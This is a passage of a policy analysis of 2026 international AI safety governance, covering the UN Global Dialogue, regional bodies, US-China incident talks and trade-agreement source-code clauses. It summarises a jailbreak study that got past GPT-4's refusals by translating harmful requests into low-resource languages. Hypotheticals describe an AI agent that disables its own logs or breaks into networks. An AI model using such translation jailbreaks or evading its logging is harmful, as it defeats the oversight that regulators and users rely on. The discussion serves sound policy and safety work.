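The Global Dialogue covered only AI, so its scope was narrower than that of the compact that created it. The European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) described it as a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation were shrinking.

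Accounts of the attendance on 6 and 7 July differ. The United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries, 84% of its members. CADE's news item *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the same number of delegations and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, and EJIL: Talk! reports the same total from nearly 170 states. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, reports around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries.

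The best figure for government attendance is 163, because it counts official delegations. The higher figures may include countries that sent only researchers, campaigners or company staff. The gap between 3,000 and 4,200 participants is harder to explain, but the larger number may include people who registered but did not come, or who followed the meeting online.

The safety session lasted just under three hours. A facilitator from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, opened it by comparing AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with the right adapter. Interoperability in this sense lets countries keep their own rules while accepting each other's tests, terms and documents. It dominated the morning, and all three questions to the first panel were about interoperability or its opposite, fragmentation. Later, everyone in the room had four minutes to discuss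 with a stranger which one priority for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI interoperability and compatibility approaches" the co-chairs should report back.

Interoperability matters for safety. A speaker from the Indian technology company Infosys said that "transparency" means different things in different rulebooks. An international technical standard requires developers to be able to explain the model, he said, while the EU's AI Act requires evidence such as system logs. A company could meet one requirement and fail the other. His firm had tried to build an AI model to translate between rulebooks, and found that a list of shared terms was not enough and that someone had to compare the individual controls each rulebook requires.

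An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that no law obliges the organisations that track AI failures to recognise each other's reports, so a lesson learned in one country may never reach regulators in another. Costa Rica wanted incident reports to be compatible before the 2027 Dialogue. Latvia proposed minimum common rules for reporting incidents, including the poisoning of training data. It had encountered this problem itself and had to remove millions of disinformation articles from a dataset.

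Incident reporting was the most specific safety measure to attract support from several governments. It also needs worldwide participation. Costa Rica and Latvia have no frontier developers, yet they proposed it without asking for computing power in return. This is some evidence against the theory of issue linkage, although both also wanted support or flexibility for countries with less capacity. Proposing a system also commits a government to much less than accepting a duty to run one.

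The Emirati adviser also cited her own government, which in June 2026 merged the mandates of its AI office, its data office and the digital government arm of its telecommunications regulator. She presented this as proof that consolidation can stay coherent, but the merger was only a month old and had no results to measure. She didn't say what would happen to safety work.

Non-government speakers gave the clearest accounts of severe risks. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report told the session that AI may make it easier to carry out attacks with biological and other serious weapons. The same speaker said that it was "an urgent and persistent problem" to keep human control over powerful agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A speaker from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said that safety standards should become stricter as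 agents grow more autonomous, comparing this to the numbered levels for self-driving cars.

Others wanted a broader discussion. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group, asked the co-chairs to interpret the safety theme broadly. He complained that people who hear "safe, secure, and trustworthy" tend to think of catastrophes, and argued that the most widespread harm was already here, because fake images and recordings make it hard to know what is real. His request shows why some people deliberately dilute the focus on safety in the narrow sense. He thought a session confined to weapons and runaway systems would have neglected safety.

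### What the co-chairs reported

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. An abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, skills and institutions still determine who benefits. The third is that developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The abstract does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "security".

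Descriptions of the full summary are consistent with this. CADE identifies digital divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation as recurring themes. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that the protection of children stood out. But the summary is 18 pages long, and it may well also report what speakers in the safety session said about advanced AI. Being reported there would matter less than being included among the convergences, which the Center on International Cooperation expects the next organisers to build on.

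The omission can't be due to a lack of interest at the top of the UN. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Secretary-General António Guterres gave the Dialogue four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Capacity is prominent in the list of convergences, but safety and red lines are missing. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, told the safety session that Guterres had also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them.

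A more likely explanation is that the co-chairs were looking for agreement. Almost every government can support more training and better protection for children. Fewer agree on who should test frontier models or when a model is too dangerous to release. A list of convergences leaves out such disputes, however much time delegates spend on them. The Center on International Cooperation similarly argues that the UN's universal membership gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

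This is a form of dilution, but mixing topics is not its main cause. A UN meeting devoted entirely to frontier safety would face the same disagreements if its co-chairs could report only what everyone accepted. The narrow French proposal to the G7 ran into the same problem. A wide agenda does make the lack of agreement on frontier risks easier to overlook, because co-chairs can still fill a summary with other achievements.

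The summary covers safety much better under the broad definition. Protecting children was prominent, as at the G7 summit in Évian. The human rights session discussed unsafe AI companions, and its panellists wanted human rights principles turned into concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines, according to eTrade for all. These concerns seem specific and important, though they do not include weapons or loss of control.

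### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI paid more attention to severe risks. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, whose 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. About a week before the Geneva meeting, the panel published a preliminary report warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

Speakers in the safety session described several of the findings. A representative of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, said the panel had found no scientific guarantee that autonomous agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some do not. He added that most states depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. Bilge Demirköz, a panel member, said the panel had documented 40 governance models and ethical guidelines. People rarely test them, and the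 testers are usually the companies developing the AI.

This took the UN process well beyond capacity-building. Training and computing power would help a country use or inspect AI, but they would not make an AI agent follow its instructions. A government that had asked the UN only for access to AI now had a warning about the technology itself from scientists the UN had convened. The report also covered more ordinary subjects, including labour markets, disinformation, sexual deepfakes and the effects of flattering chatbots on mental health. Like the Singapore Consensus, it named severe risks despite its broad scope.

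In Geneva, Demirköz had three minutes to present the report's main conclusions on fragmentation, and the moderator stopped her before she could say which countries and people are harmed most. In her closing remarks, she said that developing countries are harmed most because they rely on models they cannot inspect or adapt.

The panel's independence is open to question. ITU says that members serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments, companies and the UN, but they keep their other jobs. One member who spoke in the safety session works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, so she is a government employee. The panel's independence therefore relies heavily on members keeping their roles separate. Her job does not show that anyone influenced her, and a panel that excluded everyone with a government or industry connection would lose much of the available expertise.

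Bengio's role creates a different difficulty because he also leads the International AI Safety Report. Concordia AI's speaker noted that both groups had concluded that agents can cause severe harm before a person can intervene. Their agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from two unconnected teams. The overlap does make it easier for the two groups to divide the work.

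The panel's decision to make no recommendations is a more serious limitation. The obvious reason for it is that governments can accept a finding more easily when it doesn't commit them to a policy. Speaking for herself, the same CSIRO researcher said that independent third parties should take part in evaluations, and that a system whose risk exceeds a government's threshold should not be deployed. The panel can report the evidence behind such a rule but cannot ask governments to adopt it.

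Finlay described the intended division of labour in Geneva: "The panel provides the evidence, the dialogue provides the direction." For frontier safety in 2026, the panel provided evidence but the Dialogue did not provide direction. None of the points on which the Dialogue converged responded to the panel's warning about safeguards. Nobody had a duty to answer the panel's findings one by one, so governments could welcome the report and move on to other subjects.

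The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, which is a stronger mandate than summarising a discussion. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the panel's work to guide the consultations and structure the meeting. They could start by holding separate sessions on frontier risks and interoperability, and by asking governments to respond to the panel's findings on safeguards. Incident reporting would be a realistic subject for a first agreement, since governments of countries with no frontier developers have already proposed it.

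## AI safety in regional organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America

Many of the governments that put capacity-building first at the UN also run AI programmes through regional organisations. These programmes grew out of work on digital development, so if broad mandates push safety aside, the effect should be visible here. The regional texts contain almost nothing about weapons or loss of control, but in most cases these subjects were absent from the start rather than removed. Southeast Asian governments have since agreed to create a separate safety network.

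| Organisation | Hazards in its AI texts | Who is responsible | Money and staff | Separate safety body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Disinformation, deepfakes, fraud, bias, breaches of privacy and copyright | Digital ministers and their senior officials | Malaysia is to host a secretariat | Yes, agreed in October 2025 |
| African Union | Bias, disinformation, lost jobs, threats to privacy | The AU Commission and national governments | Depends largely on governments and outside partners | No |
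| Latin American ministerial meetings | Discrimination, threats to privacy and other human rights | Ministers, with UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF | Support from the same two bodies | No |
| APEC (Asia-Pacific) | Data breaches, online scams, malicious misuse | Working groups on the digital economy, telecommunications and jobs | South Korea pays for its own AI centre | No |

### Southeast Asia

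The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) began with voluntary advice to companies, a guide on AI governance and ethics that its digital ministers released in February 2024. The guide covered "traditional" AI and left out systems that generate text and images. Companies using it were to estimate how likely and how severe any harm from a system would be, and to decide from that how closely a person should supervise it. Under this approach, a shop's product recommendations can run unattended, while a doctor must approve a system's medical diagnosis.

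ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI in January 2025. The new version discusses six risks: misplaced trust in systems that sound human, false answers and disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private information, and bias. None of these involves weapons or losing control of a system. The recommendations go further and include incident reporting, testing, and research on alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend). Governments would need the same tools to deal with severe risks.

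ASEAN created the ASEAN AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025 in a declaration that reaffirmed an interest in AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). The network is to support ASEAN's existing meeting of senior digital officials and its working group on AI governance, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025). It will pool expertise, guide policy and promote good practice. It is separate from the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which deals with trade.

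The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, described the planned structure as a dedicated secretariat under a governing council of senior officials, with headquarters in Malaysia from early 2026. The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that the secretariat, then still planned, would be in Kuala Lumpur. A coordinating office needs technical staff and access to models to produce its own test results. Without them, it can only pass on results from elsewhere, such as Singapore's national institute.

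Malaysia's digital ministry promoted the ASEAN AI Safety Network as one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables" for its year as ASEAN's chair (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, 2025). The multitask model suggests a risk in that label, since officials who must show economic results may prefer training courses to difficult tests. But the label probably also helped by making a safety body one of the things leaders were expected to deliver that year. The network's budget and hiring will show which effect is stronger.

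ASEAN's safety work became more specific between early 2024 and early 2026, while the declarations of the global AI summits became vaguer. Both dealt with AI alongside growth and inclusion, so a broad agenda can't by itself explain why the summit declarations became vaguer. ASEAN had the advantage that neither the United States nor China is a member, so neither could block a text it disliked.

### Africa

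African Union (AU) ministers endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Minimising risks is one of its five priorities, alongside benefiting from AI, building skills and infrastructure, attracting investment and cooperating with others. The strategy depends on national governments to carry it out, but few had begun.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The African Union has 55 members, and 11 out of 41 is the only fraction within that limit that gives this percentage, so about a quarter of the members were probably not measured. A government could qualify through work on accuracy alone, so the number of states working on severe risks is probably lower.

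No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, although Kenya had a seat in the international network of safety institutes. Several countries had computer incident response teams, which help organisations recover from cyberattacks. Adding AI incidents to those teams' work would be cheaper than opening an institute in each country. It would also make safety part of a wider digital mandate, which would be an improvement in countries that would otherwise have no AI safety staff.

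Segun and colleagues divide the hazards into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, as the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* did. Their examples of malicious use are mostly political. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. OpenAI banned accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments around Ghana's presidential election.

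The paper also cites attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2020, but this evidence is weaker because the attacks happened before generative AI was in general use. They show the harm disinformation can do, but AI's contribution to such cases is still a forecast.

The section on surveillance raises a problem with copying the British or American institutes. A state-backed institute protects people from companies and criminals better than from the state that pays for it. In Uganda, police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government was using the cameras against its opponents. This problem may be why the paper's five-point plan begins with the human rights of the people most exposed to harm, and only then proposes an African AI safety institute.

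The remaining parts of the plan are public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual AU forum on AI safety and security. Segun and colleagues worry that powerful states' focus on technical questions will draw attention away from social and economic harms. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has a narrower scope than before, which partly supports their concern and leaves African governments more dependent on the UN process for some of those topics.

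### Latin America

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have mostly approached AI through ethics. Ministers and senior officials met in Santiago in October 2023 and in Montevideo a year later, with support from UNESCO and the development bank CAF. The Santiago declaration built on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and began work towards a regional council on AI. The Montevideo meeting added a roadmap for cooperation.

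UNESCO's recommendation uses the language of values, but it also takes specific positions. It opposes social scoring and mass surveillance, and it says that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The last point overlaps with concern about loss of control, but it is a principle for the people who use a system and gives engineers no way to check whether a model would shut down on command.

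Latin America's digital agenda, eLAC, is broader still, covering AI alongside internet access, digital skills and public services. Governments renewed it in November 2024, with the UN's economic commission for the region as its secretariat. The planned regional council would also be a general AI body. No Latin American government was among the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes, so the region's ministers lacked a specialist partner at home to which they could hand severe risks. This makes it harder to justify leaving those risks out of general forums than it is elsewhere.

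### APEC's AI texts

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 member economies, including the United States and China. Its decisions are voluntary and require consensus. In Gyeongju, South Korea, APEC (2025) adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 with twelve actions. Most concern skills, adoption and investment in data centres and energy. Only one, "Secure and Reliable Adoption", is mainly about whether AI systems can be trusted, and it relies on workforce, education and capacity-building policies. The initiative does not use the words "safety" or "risk".

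APEC's working groups on the digital economy and on telecommunications are responsible for the initiative and are to review its progress together each year. The initiative provides no dedicated funding. It acknowledges South Korea's decision to open an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training, innovation and information-sharing, which South Korea alone will fund and run.

China chaired APEC in 2026, and its internet regulator hosted a forum on AI in Chengdu that July. The forum produced a statement rather than the "action initiative" Brookings had expected. In it, APEC (2026) encouraged development that "prioritizes security". The Chinese version uses *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, so the phrase could equally mean "safety first". Most of the passage that follows is about reliable infrastructure and cross-border data flows. The statement's most concrete safety measure is its encouragement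 of support for open-source projects with strong safeguards. It also promises policy dialogues on AI during meetings of the digital economy group.

AI safety seemed likely to become more prominent at the APEC leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. Days earlier, China had proposed a statement that paired "safe and trusted" AI with wider use in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). The proposal also called for action against the risks of unsafe development, according to an Elbalad News report based on APEC's press release. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said members had reached an important consensus on AI-related issues, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*.

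The leaders then adopted a statement on how emerging technologies can support jobs and prosperity. In the text published by Xinhua, China's state news agency, AI appears only in the title of the 2025 initiative, and the statement identifies no hazard from AI systems. The safety it mentions is occupational safety and health, which the leaders hope technology will improve. The working group on human resources will lead the follow-up.

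This statement is plausibly a rewritten version of the Chinese proposal, but this is unconfirmed. If so, the change fits what bargaining theory predicts, because the offers of training remain and the language on unsafe development has gone. Some of the concern about risk may also have moved into the leaders' main text, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), or Shenzhen Outlook. The Chinese text encourages economies to tackle data breaches, online scams and the malicious misuse of AI and other emerging technologies.

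The English version is less direct. The sentence quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* warns of misuse of "digital and emerging technologies" and does not mention AI. The omission may have little to do with safety. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Taiwan's delegation then reported that the main disputes in Shenzhen were over concepts and terms, including "AI" and "SI", according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). Negotiators who cannot agree on a name for the technology may well avoid naming it, so the missing word is poor evidence that the text was diluted, compared with the omission of hazards.

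ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) notes that observers had expected China to make AI regulation one of its main causes as APEC host, yet the leaders only commended APEC's existing discussions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) points out that China's own policy documents address the risk of losing control of AI, so a lack of Chinese interest does not convincingly explain this outcome. APEC works by consensus, so a host can propose safety language but needs the other members' consent to keep it in the text.

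### The US-China talks on AI incidents

The most specific safety discussions in Shenzhen took place outside APEC's programme. In September 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel is meant to stop an incident or misunderstanding from growing into a security crisis. For instance, if an AI agent running on servers in one country attacked a power company in the other, officials in the first country could quickly say that their government had not ordered it.

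According to VOA (2026), the mechanism was not yet working a few days before the summit, and the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would use the APEC talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Other talks were to cover misuse. This agenda included more about severe risks than any text APEC's 21 members had adopted.

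Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to Xinhua, Xi proposed a broader aim, that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China also announced greater cooperation on AI before Washington had published its own account. An agreement that the two sides describe differently has a weak foundation, particularly when it concerns military restraint.

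The subject still matters, because the UN's Global Dialogue has no mandate to discuss it.

US and Chinese leaders have used APEC summits to discuss AI before. During APEC week in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. A year later, at the summit in Peru, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The annual summit has some value when relations are bad, because both leaders can attend without one having to visit the other.

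Trump and Xi needed APEC less in 2026 because they had already met in Beijing in May and Washington in September, and they expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They had agreed on the incident channel in Washington, without APEC's help. The APEC summit in Shenzhen gave officials a deadline and a place to meet. APEC's committees had no role in the channel, and the other 19 members had no right to use it.

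The arrangement is also fragile. The two countries are in dispute over advanced chips, and the United States tightened its restrictions on them three days before the leaders met. Trump tried to reassure Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a channel that depends on two leaders' friendship may fail during a quarrel, when the two countries would need it most.

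### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and Xi Jinping promoted at that year's APEC summit. According to Brookings, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the organisation, which has its provisional seat in the city.

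Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation. The 2025 proposal also aimed to narrow the gap in access to AI and to coordinate governance. Safety could fit under governance, but progress on innovation and access will be easier to demonstrate. At the Shanghai conference, China's economic planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, along with an action plan in which security governance is one of eight areas. Both documents came from the conference, so they are only weak evidence of what the new organisation will do.

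The 29 signatories outnumber the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration by one, but Bletchley's signatories included the United States as well as China. An organisation without the United States could still coordinate incident reports or teach regulators to test open Chinese models, which many developing countries are likely to use, though it could not arrange access to American models before their release.

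The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to protect the supply of chips and other AI technology. Days before the Shenzhen summit, it and nine partners signed a declaration on securing those supplies. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, when asked about it, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. In Pax Silica, "security" mostly means keeping technology from thieves and rivals, so a country could join both organisations and still have no one to contact about a dangerous model.

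Zeng and colleagues, writing for the China-based World Internet Conference, prefer a system centred on the UN. They consider both safety and equal access necessary, and warn that the zero-sum pursuit of technological advantage leaves less room for cooperation. They direct this criticism at export controls, but it applies equally to two sets of institutions competing for members. Each has incentives to offer technology and few incentives to ask for safety duties in return.

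### Whether access and language coverage are safety measures

Defenders of the regional programmes reply that access and local knowledge are part of safety. Their argument is strongest for language. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but they do much of that training and testing in English. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got past the safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English.

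Developers have had three years to fix that weakness, so the figure is not reliable evidence about current models. But the mechanism does not depend on one model. An attacker anywhere can use a translation program, so a safety gap in Zulu also affects people in London. The African proposal for tests in more than 25 languages would serve safety in the narrow sense, provided the tests include dangerous requests as well as everyday questions. Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's national AI centre is developing with partners across Latin America, could give researchers there similar expertise.

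Zeng and colleagues report that the number of AI incidents recorded by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. Some of the increase reflects journalists' growing interest in AI, because the OECD collects incidents from news coverage. Even so, a government with few inspectors has good reason to start with harms already reaching its citizens.

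Incident counts are a bad guide to the risk of rare disasters, as offshore drilling's record before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout showed. Many measures against present harms would also do nothing to reduce the risk of severe ones. Teaching voters to recognise deepfakes, for example, does not make it harder to design a pathogen. More computing power would let African universities examine open models, but it would not give them access to a company's models before release.

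ASEAN and the African Union pay considerable attention to safety under the broad definition, but they lack capacity under any definition. Few African states had worked on accuracy and reliability, which are ordinary requirements for software in a hospital or a bank. A government that cannot check for these will struggle to check for rarer problems.

Regional bodies could help with severe risks without reproducing the British institute's work. They could supply tests in their own languages and send incident reports to the institutes that can examine the models. ASEAN's network is the obvious place to try this because it already has a mandate to work on safety and with outside partners. Its members would have a reason to take part if the institutes shared their methods and results in return.

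## AI safety in digital trade and economic agreements

ASEAN's safety network can only advise governments, but the digital economy agreement that the same governments signed in November 2026 is legally binding. Trade agreements are the most enforceable of the broad frameworks, because a government that breaks one can face a formal dispute and lose trade benefits. They rarely mention AI safety, and affect it mainly by limiting what a government can demand from foreign companies, including those whose models it wants to inspect.

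The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which Global Affairs Canada publishes as the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, has a digital chapter that never mentions AI, but several of the chapter's rules affect it. One of them prohibits governments from making companies keep their servers in the country as a condition of doing business there. A Canadian regulator therefore couldn't require an American developer to run its model on computers in Canada, where inspectors could reach them.

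Another rule, which negotiators wrote with social media in mind, stops governments from holding online platforms liable for what their users post. A company loses this protection to the extent that it created or developed the information itself, and a court might well decide that a chatbot's developer created or developed the chatbot's output.

### What the source-code clause forbids

Article 19.16, the source-code clause, begins by barring governments from requiring access to the source code of software from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using it. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and the chapter defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. If a bank uses a program to rank loan applicants, the program's text is source code and its ranking method is an algorithm, so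 a government probably can't avoid the ban by asking only for the method.

The ban covers only foreign-owned software, so Canada could demand code from a Canadian company. It also covers only requirements, so Canada could copy a voluntary American framework from June 2026 without breaking the clause. Brookings describes that framework as letting developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The chapter excludes government purchases too, so a health ministry could insist on seeing the code of any system it buys.

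It is unclear how far the clause covers AI models. Developers write source code to train and run a model, but most of its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The chapter does not define source code, and weights are not clearly code or an algorithm, since nobody wrote them as instructions. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from an association of trade compliance professionals, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the agreement's current review. This is speculation, but it suggests that specialists consider the question open.

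The exception in the clause's second paragraph lets a regulator or court order a company to preserve its source code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The government must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. The paragraph names only the regulatory body as the recipient, even when a court gives the order, so it is unclear whether outside experts could also see the code.

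### Inspecting a model before and after an incident

Suppose Canada sets up an AI regulator, and an American company wants to sell Canadian hospitals an AI agent that manages their computer systems. Before the agent goes on sale, the regulator asks to test it on a copy of a hospital network. The source-code clause doesn't prevent this, because the regulator only needs to run the software. Many tests for dangerous capabilities also require only running the software.

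The company also claims that its agent cannot switch off its own activity logs, and the regulator wants to read the code to check. If Canada makes every developer submit source code before selling a product, access becomes a condition of sale, which the first paragraph prohibits. Canada could reply that it is carrying out a "specific" inspection of one named product. The word "inspection" supports this argument because inspectors often visit places where nobody suspects wrongdoing.

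The United States could object that a routine check on every product is not specific, and that Canada's reading would let any regulator escape the ban by calling its licensing rule a series of inspections. Canada could answer that the ban would still stop governments from demanding code to benefit local competitors. Both readings are reasonable, and the wording does not settle which is right.

If the agent is already on sale and breaks into a pharmacy's network, the regulator can open an investigation and order the company to hand over the code. The exception applies because this is plainly a specific investigation. For most software faults, access after an incident is good enough because the regulator can order a repair before many more people are harmed. It is much less useful against severe risks, where the first incident could be catastrophic.

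Canada would have two other defences for an inspection before release. The agreement's general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, but Canada would have to show that testing the running agent was not enough. A separate exception lets each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. This exception is easier to invoke, but using it against a close ally's hospital software could cause a political dispute.

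### A newer clause with different exceptions

The trade agreement that the European Union and Britain concluded in December 2020, a few months after the USMCA took effect, has a broader ban. Neither side may require source code from the other's companies, whether or not access is a condition of sale. But the clause does not mention algorithms, and its different exceptions cover courts, competition authorities, and regulators acting under laws on "public safety with regard to users online". It also confirms that the agreement's general and security exceptions can apply to certification procedures, which check a product against a standard.

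If a British regulator wanted to read the code of a French company's hospital agent before release, it could set up a certification scheme and argue that reading the code was necessary for safety. The exception for online safety does not depend on a specific investigation, so it could also support an early inspection, but it applies more clearly to a chatbot that harms its users than to an agent that attacks a pharmacy. After a break-in, a court could order the company to disclose the code, while a regulator acting alone would need one of the other exceptions. This agreement is clearer than the USMCA about inspections before release, but it gives regulators less access to code after an incident.

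### Whether the exceptions are enough

Critics of the USMCA clause focus on timing. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, argued in its comments on the agreement's review that the exception allows redress only after documented harm. It also pointed out a circular problem, since a regulator may need to see the code to find grounds for an investigation. In the hospital example, nobody would know that the agent could switch off its logs until it did. The group adds that the clause limits outside audits, a concern the exception's wording supports.

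Public Citizen reads the exception more strictly than its wording requires. The group mentions investigations and proceedings, but the clause also lists inspections and examinations, which don't require any prior harm. Behavioural tests can also give a regulator grounds to investigate before anyone gets hurt. For example, if an AI agent switched off its logs during a trial, the regulator could open an investigation and demand the code that day.

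Technology companies defend the clause as protection against forced technology transfer, in which a government makes a foreign company reveal its secrets in return for market access. *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA*, from the software industry association BSA, calls the agreement's digital rules a cornerstone of American economic and national security strategy. Another industry group, CCIA (2025), says the rules have left governments enough flexibility to change their domestic laws. It also argues that the spread of these rules to agreements between other countries shows a growing consensus.

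The worry about forced transfer is legitimate, especially where a government owns or favours domestic AI companies, because a safety inspection could become a pretext for copying a rival's product. That risk justifies strict confidentiality, which the exception already requires, but it does not justify making inspectors wait for an incident. Negotiators could remove much of the uncertainty by stating that safety regulators may read code before release.

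Legal texts set out what governments have permitted each other to do, but only disputes would show what happens when one of them objects. No trade panel is known to have ruled on whether a safety regulator may demand an AI developer's source code. This could be because the source code clause causes no problems, or because governments avoid writing rules that might provoke a complaint, as the drafters of environmental treaties did. Such caution would be visible only in early drafts of national laws.

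### The American reversal and the WTO text

The United States promoted source-code clauses for years, then changed its position. In October 2023, Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, withdrew American support in the WTO's e-commerce negotiations for proposals on source code, cross-border data flows and the location of servers. Her office said many countries, including the United States, were still reconsidering their approach to data and source code and needed room for that debate. The change did not amend the USMCA, so the United States remained bound by that agreement's source-code rule, which it no longer wanted to extend to other countries.

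Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the WTO talks, published a text in July 2024 without a source-code clause. The United States still did not endorse it. The outcome weakens CCIA's claim of a growing consensus, although the clause might have survived if its main supporter had not withdrawn. Without the clause, governments can inspect code unless another agreement prevents it, but the text does not require them to.

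Global rules on digital trade weakened further in March 2026, when a long-standing WTO ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions expired. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* argues that this makes regional agreements more important. Whether a developer must show its code may increasingly depend on where it is based and where it sells.

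### Two digital economy agreements

Digital economy agreements cover subjects that older trade chapters omit, including AI. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed an early one, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), in 2020, and South Korea joined later. Its article on AI commits governments to try to promote ethical and governance frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI, and to try to take account of principles such as transparency and fairness. The article doesn't name any hazards or require any tests. But DEPA also has no source-code clause, so it doesn't prevent a government from going further.

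ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is newer and much larger. According to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, member states signed it on 14 November 2026 after talks that began in September 2023, and it will take effect 180 days later, in May 2027. The first projects may include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. Countries that are ready can start on a project while others join later.

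ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) made a much bigger claim, that DEFA would be the first trade pact to require shared facilities for testing AI and "common safeguards for 'high-impact' models" in all ten countries then in ASEAN. If so, DEFA would be the best example of a broad economic agreement that strengthens AI safety. But the two sources ITU cites date from November 2024 and May 2025, more than a year before the negotiations ended.

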